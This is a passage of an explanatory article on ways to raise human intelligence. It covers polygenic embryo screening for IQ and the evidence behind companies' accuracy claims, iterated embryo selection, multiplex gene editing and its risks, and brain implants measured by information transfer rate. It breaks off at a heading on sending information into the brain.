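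Truthdig describes a patient in Texas whose case shows how quickly embryos run out. Doctors collected 22 eggs, but only six embryos developed far enough for a chromosome test, which classed four of them as normal. The first transfer ended in a miscarriage, the next two produced no pregnancy, and the fourth led to the birth of a son. She was not selecting for intelligence. If she had transferred the embryos in order of predicted IQ, highest first, and had the same results, her son would have come from the lowest-ranked embryo.

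Gwern modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients and estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points, compared with the 3 points that the best score of the time could yield from ten embryos. If the losses stayed the same, a score with an R² of 0.19 would raise his estimates to roughly 0.9 and 1.6 points. Couples who used IVF only to select embryos would probably be more fertile than these patients and lose fewer embryos, so their gains should be larger. The number of usable embryos still limits the gain as much as the accuracy of the score does.

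His estimates of the financial return were low because the IQ gains were small. When he counted what a higher IQ might be worth to the child, selection lost an average of $358 using the lowest published value of an IQ point and gained an average of $6,230 using the highest, in 2016 dollars.

### Better scores since 2014

Scores have improved greatly since Shulman and Bostrom wrote. Association studies of traits related to cognition grew from fewer than 10,000 people in 2008 to more than a million in 2018. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Cell* that selection would add about 2.5 IQ points in a typical cycle with five viable embryos and about 3 with ten, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Under the formula, those gains imply an R² of roughly 0.04.

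By 2026, at least two companies claimed scores several times as accurate. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, reports that Herasight screens embryos for IQ, height and longevity. Herasight's researchers built their score mainly from UK Biobank, a database of British volunteers, and tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings excluded from the data used to build it. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* reports that the score had an R² of 0.164 for a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, and that no earlier score had exceeded 0.10.

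That result does not account for family relationships. Between siblings, a polygenic score one standard deviation higher went with a test score 0.355 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.406 in the whole sample. Squaring 0.355 gives an R² of 0.126, and with that value the formula gives a gain of 5.8 points for the best of ten embryos.

Herasight argues that even this is too low, because the Biobank test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their two scores correlate at only 0.607. This noise lowers the measured correlation between any predictor and the ability the test is meant to measure. The standard correction divides that correlation by the square root of the test's reliability: 0.355 ÷ √0.607 = 0.456. This raises the R² to 0.21 and the gain from ten embryos to 7.4 points.

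The correction makes sense because parents care about a child's ability, not luck on a short quiz. But it assumes that the stable part of a person's score on 13 verbal and numerical questions is general ability. To check this, the company's researchers also fitted models that combined several tests. These gave about 0.44 in both the British adults and a separate sample of American children, which would mean a gain of 7.2 points from ten embryos. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the one short test.

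Nucleus made a bolder claim in September 2026, when its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that a new model "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker traces the number to the company's technical paper, where 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents would gain that much only if they would otherwise have implanted the lowest-scoring embryo. The expected gain over an average embryo is about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

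The smaller figures are at least consistent with the accuracy Nucleus reports. The company says its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, after a correction for the reliability of the same Biobank test. Putting 0.19 into the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five.

Nucleus also says its score already captures about 62 per cent of the variance that common variants can explain. If so, a perfect score built from common variants would have an R² of about 0.31 and add about 9 points with ten embryos, the same ceiling Gwern calculated a decade earlier. Rare variants could raise the limit a little. Recent whole-genome analyses cited in Herasight's paper suggest that common and rare variants together explain 33 to 40 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability, and an R² of 0.40 would give 10.3 points. If the companies' figures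 are right, most of the improvement available to one round of selection may already have happened.

Orchid and Genomic Prediction also sell polygenic screening, alongside Herasight and Nucleus, according to Live Science. The products cover much more than intelligence. Nucleus says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, and hair and eye colour, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

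### Who has checked the companies' figures?

The evidence for both scores comes mainly from the companies that sell them. Herasight paid for its study, and every author is an employee who holds shares in the company. The study passed peer review, but Herasight withheld the details of how it builds the score because it regards them as commercial secrets. All three reviewers at first asked for those details, and one strongly recommended rejecting the paper without them. The editor accepted it but acknowledged that nobody outside the company can verify the reported accuracy without those details.

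Outsiders can check other parts of the work. The paper describes its sibling comparisons in enough detail for any researcher with access to the data to repeat them. It also applies the same methods to a simpler score built from published results. This supports its general finding that such scores predict differences between siblings, but does not confirm the accuracy of the product Herasight sells.

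The independent study at King's College London gives reason for caution because its scores lost about half their predictive power when comparing siblings. Herasight's lost only about a quarter, measured as variance explained. One possible reason is that the company excluded data on years of education from its score, because earlier work had shown that such data predict poorly within families. The two studies also used different people, ages and tests. Independent researchers could settle the matter by running the commercial scores on siblings whose data the companies have never seen.

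Nucleus says that it tested its model on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank. Its claims have faced one outside review, which covered its advertising rather than its science. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately determine which of several embryos will have the highest IQ, after concluding that the company had not shown it could do so. Nucleus planned to appeal, and Freedom Bunker had found no ruling by early November.

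### How certain is the result for one child?

A gain of 7 points is an average over many families, and individual results would vary widely. Suppose that Nucleus's score is as accurate as the company says and that half of the variance in IQ is between siblings, which gives siblings a standard deviation of about 10.6 points around their family's average. A child from the top-ranked of ten embryos would then have a higher IQ than a child from one of the other nine, picked at random, about 70 per cent of the time. The chance that the top-ranked embryo would beat all nine is much lower.

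The advertising watchdog could therefore be right even if the company's average is correct. A score can shift the odds without being accurate enough to identify the best embryo. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, an article on regulation, similarly says that disease scores can be used for screening but cannot diagnose an individual. Couples with few embryos face a further problem because siblings are genetically alike. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* lists this similarity among the technology's main limits, along with low predictive power and uneven performance across populations and environments.

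Defenders of screening can reply that parents with several healthy embryos must pick one somehow. They can argue that a weak prediction is better than none, provided the parents understand how weak it is and the test does not lead them to discard embryos they may later need. This argument is strongest for couples already having IVF. It gives a fertile couple little reason to undergo hormone treatment and egg collection for an expected gain of a few IQ points.

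### Side effects on other traits

Selecting for one trait can change others, because many genetic variants affect more than one. Earlier studies found that some variants associated with higher cognitive ability are also associated with autism and anorexia. Parents who selected only for IQ might unknowingly raise their child's risk of both conditions.

Herasight's researchers looked for such effects in 20 psychological traits among the American children and found mostly favourable ones. Children with higher polygenic scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD and fewer psychotic-like experiences, and showed no sign of more autistic traits. But the children were unrelated, so differences in family background could explain part of the pattern. At 9 and 10, most were also too young to have developed anorexia. A comparison of British siblings across 19 diseases found a clear link only with high blood pressure,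 which was less common in siblings with higher scores.

Gwern recommends ranking embryos on many traits at once, each weighted by its importance. A raised risk of schizophrenia would then count against an embryo even if its predicted IQ was high. The expected gain in IQ would be smaller than from selecting on IQ alone, since the embryo with the best overall profile will often not be the one with the highest predicted IQ.

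Bostrom and Sandberg ask why evolution has not already made a proposed improvement. This question, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge, is a weaker objection to embryo selection than to drugs, because each embryo is a combination of the parents' genes that ordinary conception could have produced. A hidden drawback of the favourable variants might still explain why the less favourable ones remain common, but many healthy people would already be living with it.

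### Professional bodies and the law

In December 2025 two committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the leading US professional body for fertility doctors, called polygenic embryo screening nascent and unproven and concluded that it "should not be used clinically at this time". *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, also calls the method experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical results. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes scientists as divided, even as professional organisations call the companies' promises premature and reckless.

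Some of this criticism concerns disease and does not carry over neatly to intelligence. In *What's the use?*, a commentary on modelling of disease risk by Todd Lencz and colleagues, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) stressed how few benefits the models predict from selecting against traits that depend on many genes. The objection that clinical results are missing applies to every trait, and the companies cannot answer it soon. According to Gwern, the first baby whose parents had used polygenic selection was born in mid-2020, so nobody has yet measured the adult intelligence of a selected child. Comparing adult siblings is a reasonable substitute, because each sibling inherits a random half of each parent's genes, but it cannot reveal harm from the biopsy or the freezing, or show how parents treat a child they chose for a high score.

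Laws vary between countries, and clinics offer polygenic screening in only some of them. The Live Science article calls the technology "dangerously underregulated". Two of the checks Nucleus faced in the United States came from outside medical law. The advertising watchdog can only recommend changes, and New York's transit authority rejected two of the company's subway slogans, "Have a girl" and "Have a boy", but accepted "IQ is 50% genetic". That slogan refers to the share of variation in IQ between people that is due to genes. A test can predict a smaller share in an embryo, 19 per cent by the company's own account.

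### Small gains and very high scores

Steve Hsu, a physicist who co-founded Genomic Prediction, has suggested that parents would want a test that gave their child "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". The claim is more plausible than it sounds, because a small rise in the average of a normal distribution can greatly increase the share of people at the top. About 2.3 per cent of people have an IQ above 130. If a group's average were 107 instead of 100, with the same spread, 6.3 per cent would, which is nearly three times as many.

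That assumes ten embryos, no failed transfers and a score as accurate as the companies say. With an average gain of 3 points, the share above 130 would be 3.6 per cent. The effect on a country would also depend on how many parents took part. Gwern doubts that more than about 10 per cent of the US population would ever use a method that requires IVF. If 10 per cent of children gained the full 7 points, the share of all children above 130 would rise from 2.3 to 2.7 per cent.

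A rise of that size could matter to a country's universities and laboratories once the children grew up, but it would not produce anyone beyond the present human range. For much larger changes, Shulman and Bostrom considered selection over several generations and eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, which would supply far more embryos than any IVF patient can.

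## Could repeated selection or gene editing go much further?

The gain from a single round of selection grows slowly with the number of embryos. With a polygenic score that has an R² of 0.16, the best of ten embryos has a predicted IQ 6.5 points above the batch average, compared with 10.6 points for the best of 100 and 13.8 for the best of 1,000. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) estimate that a change of one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, would require tens of thousands of embryos per couple.

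Two proposals would get around this limit. One is to repeat the selection over many generations of embryos in a laboratory, without waiting for any of them to grow up. The other is to edit the DNA of a single embryo.

### Ten generations in a few years

The first proposal is iterated embryo selection. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with describing it in its current form in 2009. It relies on in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory, and it has four steps:

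1. A laboratory reads the DNA of a batch of embryos and keeps those with the highest polygenic scores.
2. Technicians take stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of cell, from the chosen embryos.
3. They turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm. Bostrom allowed up to six months for these to mature.
4. They fertilise the eggs with sperm derived from a different chosen embryo. This produces a new batch, and the cycle starts again.

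A clinic would implant an embryo only from the last batch, so nobody would be born from the earlier ones. At six months per generation, ten generations would take five years, compared with about 250 years through ordinary human reproduction.

Repeating the selection works better than enlarging the batch because each cycle starts from a higher average. One couple's embryos can contain only that couple's genes, and most of the embryos are close to the middle of the range. Crossing chosen embryos from two couples combines favourable variants from four people, and the next batch varies around the new, higher average. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave these gains in IQ points:

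| Selection | Gain |
|---|---|
| Best of 10, once | 11.5 |
| Best of 100, once | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000, once | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for five generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, for ten generations | under 130 |

Bostrom thought that people conceived after many cycles of selection might on average equal or somewhat exceed the most intelligent person who has ever lived. If only one child in 400 came from such embryos, he expected those children to dominate the top ranks of science, law, medicine and engineering. In their 2014 paper, Shulman and Bostrom thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable "very large changes" if the technique worked in humans.

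Gwern guessed that iterated selection would cost between $1 million and $100 million. A laboratory would need to do it only once, because the final cell lines could supply embryos to many families. But the children would have little or no genetic connection to the parents who raised them, which would deter many couples. Crossing the final embryos with the original donors' cells would restore some of that connection, but Gwern expects it to undo most of the selection.

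### Why the estimates are upper limits

The arithmetic behind gains of 100 IQ points is simple. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version that are equally common. Suppose also that all the variants have equal effects and together account for half the variance in IQ. Everyone carries two copies of each variant, so an average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000. The standard deviation between people is √(20,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 71 copies. This corresponds to 15 × √0.5 = 10.6 IQ points, so each extra favourable copy adds about 0.15 points.

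On these assumptions, someone would need 600 extra favourable copies to gain 90 points, which would raise the favourable share from 50 to 53 per cent. Only about one person in a billion has an IQ of 190, because chance almost never produces even that small an excess. Selection over several generations could produce it.

By the same calculation, a person with all 20,000 favourable copies would have an IQ of 1,600. That figure is not credible, and it shows that adding up small effects cannot be used to find the point at which they stop being additive.

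Bostrom's figures assume a score that captures all the common genetic variation, but existing scores are much weaker. Gains are proportional to the square root of R², so replacing his implied R² of 0.5 with 0.16 would reduce the ten-generation ceiling from 130 points to about 74.

He wrote "under" because selection also uses up the variation it depends on. Once every embryo in a line has two copies of the favourable variant, selection can achieve nothing more at that place in the genome. Strong selection can also discard useful variants carried by rejected embryos. Gwern notes that a laboratory would have to weigh fast gains in each generation against such losses. Starting with more donors would help but cost more.

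The predictions would also get worse as selection went on. Each new generation of eggs and sperm reshuffles the chromosomes and separates some of the markers in a score from the variants they stand for. Researchers normally correct an inaccurate score by testing it on people, but after five cycles there would be no people with the resulting genomes to test.

Finally, researchers estimated the genetic effects from people within the ordinary range of intelligence. A straight line can fit that range well and still be badly wrong outside it. Even if the brain kept improving, IQ tests could not confirm a gain of 100 points.

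### Eggs and sperm from other cells

By 2014, researchers had used stem cells to make eggs and sperm that produced fertile mice, but in humans they had made only cells that resembled eggs or sperm. An expert whom Bostrom quoted thought human use might be "10 or even 50 years in the future", and ten years have now passed. Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* notes that laboratories have since succeeded with many kinds of animal, while human eggs and sperm have remained elusive.

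The best-known human result came in September 2025 from Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University. The researchers removed the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from a donated human egg and replaced it with the nucleus of a skin cell. A skin cell has 46 chromosomes but an egg needs 23, so the group developed a step called "mitomeiosis", which makes the egg discard half of them, according to EMJ's *Human Skin Cells Become Eggs in Lab*. The group then fertilised the eggs with sperm.

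They made 82 eggs this way. About seven (just under 9 per cent) developed for six days, to the stage at which a clinic would normally transfer an embryo. Axios' *Scientists turn human skin cells into "functional" eggs* (2025) reports that all the embryos had chromosomal abnormalities and that the group grew none of them further. According to HealthDay's *Scientists grow egg cells from human skin in new study* (2025), the abnormalities meant the eggs would not produce healthy embryos.

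An egg needs exactly one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, so a cell with 23 chromosomes can still have the wrong set. Ordinary egg formation lines up the pairs before separating them. If a cell divided its chromosomes at random, each pair would separate correctly half the time, and all 23 would do so about once in 8.4 million attempts. A usable method will therefore need something close to the natural sorting process.

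Mitalipov called the work "a significant step forward" in Michigan Public's *Scientists create human eggs in the lab, using skin cells* (2025), which is fair for infertility treatment. It could one day help women who have no eggs of their own, or let two men have a child related to both of them. It is a much smaller step toward iterated selection, because each new egg uses up a donated one, and a shortage of eggs is what limits selection now. At the Oregon success rate, a laboratory would need about 117 donated eggs to get ten embryos, and more if some were unhealthy. Stem cells could in principle supply almost unlimited numbers of eggs, because they multiply before they turn into eggs.

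Iterated selection also demands more than fertility treatment, because ten cycles of selection require the process to work ten times in a row, whereas a couple needs it to work only once. Mistakes could build up along the way. Some would be epigenetic, meaning that they affect the chemical marks controlling which genes a cell uses but leave the DNA sequence unchanged, so a polygenic score would not detect them. Ordinary breeding exposes serious defects because every generation has to survive and reproduce, but iterated selection would not produce a living person until after the final cycle.

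### Editing many variants in one embryo

Gene editing could avoid the need for repeated generations of selection. In the best-known method, CRISPR–Cas9, a guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and the sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. The announcement caused international outrage, and He went to prison.

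He was trying to change one inherited characteristic with a known target. Raising intelligence would require hundreds of changes because each variant has such a small effect. Visscher and colleagues note that variants associated with a trait usually shift it by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points, the same as in the example with 10,000 variants. An edit that replaced both copies would therefore add at most about 0.3 points.

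Gene editing is attractive because its gains would grow in proportion to the number of edits. In his rough notes *Embryo editing*, Gwern contrasts this with selection, where each further point requires disproportionately more embryos. Choosing among ten embryos with a polygenic score from 2013 could add at most 2.58 IQ points. Nine edits worth 0.3 points each would match that, and 300 would add 90 points. A participant in the online discussion *What does LessWrong EA think of human intelligence* similarly claimed that a number of edits "in the low hundreds" could make someone more intelligent than any human who has ever lived. That claim requires every edit to change a variant whose effect is near the top of the usual range, in an embryo with two unfavourable copies.

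Editing also requires researchers to know which variants affect the trait, because changing one that is only correlated with it would do nothing. A study may find that a group of neighbouring variants is associated with higher scores without showing which one is responsible. Larger studies of people with more varied ancestry help identify it, because different populations inherit different combinations of variants. Researchers can also edit cells in a dish to see whether a variant changes the proteins the cells make. Even for common diseases, researchers know few causal variants with certainty. If half of 300 edits changed the wrong variant, the expected gain would fall from 90 points to 45, while every edit would still carry a risk.

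One such risk is an off-target change, in which the enzyme cuts a stretch of DNA that resembles the intended one. Suppose each edit has a 1 per cent chance of causing a harmful change elsewhere. An embryo with ten edits would have about a 90 per cent chance of escaping harm, but one with 300 edits would have only a 5 per cent chance. If the risk were 0.1 per cent per edit, the embryo with 300 edits would have a 74 per cent chance. Making many edits therefore requires much higher precision than a treatment that changes one gene.

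Another problem is mosaicism, in which some cells of an embryo carry an edit and others don't. It can happen when the editing tool is still active after the fertilised egg has divided. A biopsy of a few cells may then misrepresent the rest. Laboratories could avoid this by editing stem cells, checking them and making eggs or sperm only from those edited correctly, but that would again depend on in vitro gametogenesis.

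### The 2025 model and its critics

Visscher and colleagues calculated how common five diseases would be among people with up to ten edits to associated variants. They assumed that every edit worked and that the variants caused the associations. In their calculations, coronary artery disease fell from 6 per cent to 0.1 per cent, type 2 diabetes from 10 to 0.2, and schizophrenia from 1 to 0.1, but depression fell only from 15 to 9. Edits at five places in the genome lowered LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

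The cholesterol result is a poor guide to intelligence, which the study did not model. A few edits can greatly lower cholesterol because some rare variants are strongly protective and nearly everyone lacks them. Ten edits worth 0.3 points each would raise IQ by only 3 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

The assumption about causes matters a lot even for disease. Coronary artery disease became about 32 times rarer with ten correct edits, but only 9.5 times rarer if the two most important variants were the wrong ones.

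Visscher and colleagues thought that editing tens or hundreds of causal variants might become technically possible in about 30 years, based on the speed of progress since CRISPR editing began in 2012. But they called it highly uncertain whether editing on this scale would ever be practical or desirable. Laboratories have already built versions of CRISPR that can make dozens of separate edits.

*Nature*, which had published the model, also published a reply from a group of scientists. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) argued that the technology's risks are considerable and its benefits uncertain. *Nature*'s editorial, *We need to talk about human genome editing* (2025), accepted that editing could reduce common diseases in a few decades and urged societies to prepare. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* used the word "eugenics" in its headline and pointed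 out that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing.

Visscher and colleagues list most of the technical objections themselves. Their model shows how much disease perfect edits would prevent, but it is no evidence that anyone can make them. The debate is mainly about whether such calculations are worth publishing decades before anyone could safely act on them.

### Would very large gains be healthy?

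Advocates of large gains have good evidence for one of their main assumptions, that the effects of genetic variants mostly add together. If variants interacted strongly, the effect of an edit would depend on the rest of the person's genome. Visscher and colleagues report that human studies and selection experiments on other organisms have found most genetic variation to be additive. But the human studies involve combinations of variants that occur naturally, so they provide little evidence about someone with hundreds more favourable copies than anyone has ever had.

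Side effects on other traits are a more serious concern, since some variants that protect against one disease raise the risk of another. A laboratory can include known risks in its score, but it can't account for harms that nobody has measured. Variants with large effects also tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has been removing them.

Visscher and colleagues modelled the danger as stabilising selection, in which individuals near the average do better than those at either extreme. Fitness in their model covers illness and early death as well as fertility. It fell substantially when edits greatly changed a trait under strong stabilising selection. In some cases an embryo might not survive. Nobody knows how strongly this applies to intelligence at levels no human has reached.

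Gwern would reply that genetic variants for higher intelligence are generally associated with less disease. Bostrom offered a possible reason. Each person carries perhaps hundreds of slightly harmful mutations, and intelligence may differ between people partly because some carry more of them. Correcting these mutations, which he called genetic "spell-checking", might improve both health and intelligence.

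The idea is plausible, but rare variants seem to explain only a little of the variation in cognitive ability beyond what common variants explain, which limits how large the effect could be. The association between cognitive ability and better health also has exceptions, such as autism and anorexia.

A gain of 30 IQ points is much easier to defend than one of 100. It would put an average child at 130, a level that millions of healthy people already reach, whereas a gain of 100 would put the child at 200, which no healthy person is known to have reached.

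### Editing the brains of adults

If Visscher and colleagues' 30-year estimate is right, the first children with many edits could be born around 2055. If they took Bostrom's 20 to 25 years to grow up, they would start productive work between 2075 and 2080. Editing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Adults could also consent to the risks, and changes confined to the brain would not pass to their children.

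The main difficulty in editing an adult's brain is reaching enough cells. An embryo begins as one cell, and every later cell inherits a change made to that first one. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, so treating even 1 per cent of them would mean making hundreds of edits in each of 860 million cells. Approved gene-editing treatments do not have this problem. The New World's *Critical mass gene editing* explains that for the sickle-cell therapy Casgevy, doctors edit blood-forming cells outside the body and return them to the patient. Doctors cannot do this with neurons.

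Editing the genes of adults would probably also produce smaller gains. Bostrom argued that changing an embryo can shape the brain as it develops, whereas changing an adult can only adjust a brain that has already formed. A variant that affects how neurons connect before birth may do nothing for a 40-year-old. The participant who thought a few hundred edits to an embryo could produce a genius called editing adults "extremely unpromising".

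### What advocates of strong enhancement prefer

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wants many more people to be able to solve very hard problems, compared the options in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He appealed to specialists in reproductive biology, stem cells, biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces to work on them, and to wealthy donors to pay for projects. His summary table gives numbers for the methods, but he labelled all the numbers "made-up", and they are better read as one informed advocate's guesses than as forecasts.

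Some readers disputed his order. One reply to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argued that he had placed brain emulation too far in the future, citing the prediction market Manifold's 48 per cent chance of it by 2039. Another reader replied that Manifold is weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because its users have strong incentives to bet on questions that will be settled soon. Another thought he had underrated brain-computer interfaces.

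Advocates also disagree about whether to develop modest enhancements first. *FAQ* defends going straight for large effects, arguing that the hard part is finding any method that raises general intelligence, and that such a method could probably be made much stronger. This fits editing fairly well, since a laboratory that could safely make 20 useful edits would have a clear way to try for 200. The argument fits drugs badly, because methylphenidate improves attention a little in healthy adults, but a larger dose would not produce a large gain in intelligence.

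## Can a brain implant make a healthy person more intelligent?

Surgeons can put an implant into an adult, so this route would avoid the wait for gene-edited children to grow up. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) already exist, and trial participants who are paralysed or have lost their speech use them to move cursors, type and speak. These devices restore part of an ability that most people still have. To make a healthy person more intelligent, an implant would have to let them solve problems that they could not solve with working hands, a keyboard and a screen.

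### From neurons to a cursor

Neurons communicate with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode beside a neuron picks up its spikes as small changes in voltage. Surgeons usually put the electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. After a spinal injury this area still produces commands when the person tries to move, but they no longer reach the muscles.

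A computer counts the spikes at each electrode over very short intervals, and a program called a decoder converts the counts into an output, such as the speed of a cursor. To set up the decoder, researchers ask the person to try to follow a moving target. They then know which movement the person intended at each moment and can calculate which spike rates went with it.

The simplest decoders are weighted sums, like polygenic scores. Suppose that at rest one neuron fires 20 times a second and another 15 times, and that the rule for rightward speed is

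speed = 4 × (first rate − 20) − 2 × (second rate − 15).

If an attempt to move right changes the rates to 30 and 10, the cursor moves right at 4 × 10 + 2 × 5 = 50 pixels a second. Real decoders combine signals from many more neurons, and many use neural networks instead of a simple sum. They don't have to be perfect, because the person watches the cursor and corrects its course.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, makes the best-known implant. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads that carry about 1,000 electrodes in total into the brain. According to Tesla Mag, a French site relying on Neuralink's own publications, participants first control a cursor by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

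Decoders for typing and speech work similarly but predict letters or sounds. In BrainGate, an American research trial, participants try to move their fingers as if tapping keys, and the decoder predicts which letters they meant. For speech, the electrodes go into areas that control the mouth and throat. According to Wyde (2026), a newsletter, Neuralink's system matches activity there to phonemes, the smallest units of sound, and combines them into words that a computer speaks. Its user, Kenneth Shock, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He first spoke sentences aloud to give the software examples to learn from.

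All of these devices detect attempts to move or speak. A healthy person's muscles carry out such attempts without a decoder.

### Information transfer rate

An interface's information transfer rate is the number of bits of useful information it transmits per second, after allowing for errors. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit if both answers are equally likely, and a choice among N equally likely options conveys log₂N bits.

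In a typical cursor test, one square in a grid lights up and the person has to click on it. Suppose the grid has 32 rows and 32 columns. That makes 1,024 squares, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, each correct click conveys 10 bits. In one minute the person clicks 50 right squares and 2 wrong ones. A common scoring rule subtracts the wrong clicks from the right ones:

rate = (right − wrong) × log₂N ÷ seconds = 48 × 10 ÷ 60 = 8 bits per second.

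On a grid of 16 squares, each click would convey 4 bits, so the same score would take 120 net clicks a minute. Bigger squares are easier to hit, which partly makes up for the extra clicks. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick found that reaction time rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies a constant number of bits per second however hard the task is. Paul Fitts then extended the idea to movement by expressing the difficulty of reaching a target in bits and dividing by the time taken, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains.

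Different tests can give the same device different scores. Neuralink says an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second on its test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the mouse scored about 5 to 6, and the Brainfingers interface scored less than 0.5. A score of 6 bits per second could therefore be excellent or mediocre, depending on the test, so a comparison with a mouse on the same test is more informative than the number alone.

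Estimates of the information rate of text also need adjusting, because readers of English can often guess the next letter. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses an estimate of about 1 bit per character. An expert typist who produces 120 five-letter words a minute types 10 characters a second, and so conveys about 10 bits per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits, and the same typing would convey almost 48 bits per second.

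### What implants had achieved by late 2026

In a 2017 Stanford study, three paralysed volunteers controlled cursors with implants wired to outside equipment. One of them reached four times the previous record, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes how another Stanford group decoded the attempted speech of one woman with ALS. The BrainGate typing system had two users, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. The user with the spinal cord injury was faster, and the decoder got 1.6 per cent of that person's words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

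The table gives these results in the same unit. The text figures assume five characters per word and 1 bit per character, and are not reduced to account for errors.

| Task | Speed | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, 2017 | | 1.4 to 3.7 | Popular Science |
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Attempted speech, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 5.2 | Wu Tsai Neuro |
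| Typing, BrainGate, 2026 | up to 22 words a minute | 1.8 | Scientific American |
| Typing, Neuralink, 2026 | up to 40 words a minute | 3.3 | Tesla Mag |
| Cursor, Neuralink, 2026 | | 8 to just over 10 | Tesla Mag |

The Neuralink figures are the company's own, and its typing speed is hard to compare with BrainGate's because it was reported without an error rate. The company says several participants reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range of an able-bodied mouse user, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. That is an enormous gain for someone who could not use a computer at all, but it would add almost nothing for someone who can already use a mouse.

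Typing and speech through brain implants remain slower than normal. The faster BrainGate user reached 81 per cent of the average smartphone typing speed of able-bodied people his age, according to Live in the Future. The Stanford speech decoder reached 62 words a minute, compared with the 160 that Zheng and Meister cite as a comfortable pace for a spoken presentation. Neuralink's target for its speech trial, VOICE, is 140 words a minute. In September 2026 a participant in that trial told his wife "I love you" in a reconstruction of his voice, but this does not show the system's usual speed or accuracy.

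The best brain implants for cursor control transmit about a tenth of the 100 bits per second that Vinge had in mind for stroke patients, and people with paralysis already find them useful. One Neuralink participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. Vinge was right that a slow link would help patients, but they need far less than 100 bits per second, which by Zheng and Meister's method is ten times what an expert typist conveys.

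The number of users is growing quickly from a very low base. Neuralink had implanted three people by the end of 2024, had 12 users in September 2025 and reported 21 participants in January 2026. In November 2026 it said that it had worked with more than 30 and that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that permission for a trial is not approval of the device.

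Other American companies have made different trade-offs. Synchron puts its electrodes inside a blood vessel, which spares the brain tissue but picks up a much weaker signal. Paradromics, like Neuralink, puts electrodes into the brain itself. Its *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's Connexus device, based on a benchmark the company designed to measure how much information a device can carry. No participant in the trials described here has communicated at close to that rate.

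### Do more electrodes help?

Research implants have typically had about 100 electrodes. Neuralink's has about 1,000, and the company plans to increase that to 3,000. Even a 3,000-electrode implant would sample only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

Speed has not risen in step with the number of electrodes. A tenfold increase would have taken the 2017 record from 3.7 to 37 bits per second, but Neuralink's best users reach a little over 10. The case of its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, suggests that the number of electrodes did not limit his speed. Many of the threads in his brain slipped out of place after the operation, leaving about 15 per cent of the electrodes working. With those 150 or so he scored 9.51 bits per second, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. That is about as fast as a healthy person using a mouse.

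Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why adding electrodes might bring diminishing returns. Extra electrodes raise an interface's raw capacity, but only part of the activity they record carries information about what the person is doing, and only part of that becomes something the person has chosen to express. Extra electrodes also make decoding more accurate, so early improvements can be large. Once the decoder rarely makes mistakes, the main limit is how quickly the person can decide what to do next.

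Speech decoders still make enough mistakes that more electrodes can help. Jiang's argument is mainly against the hope that the gains will continue far beyond the speed of healthy people. Arbaugh's score fits that argument better than it fits the hope, though it is only one case, on one kind of task.

### Sending information into the brain

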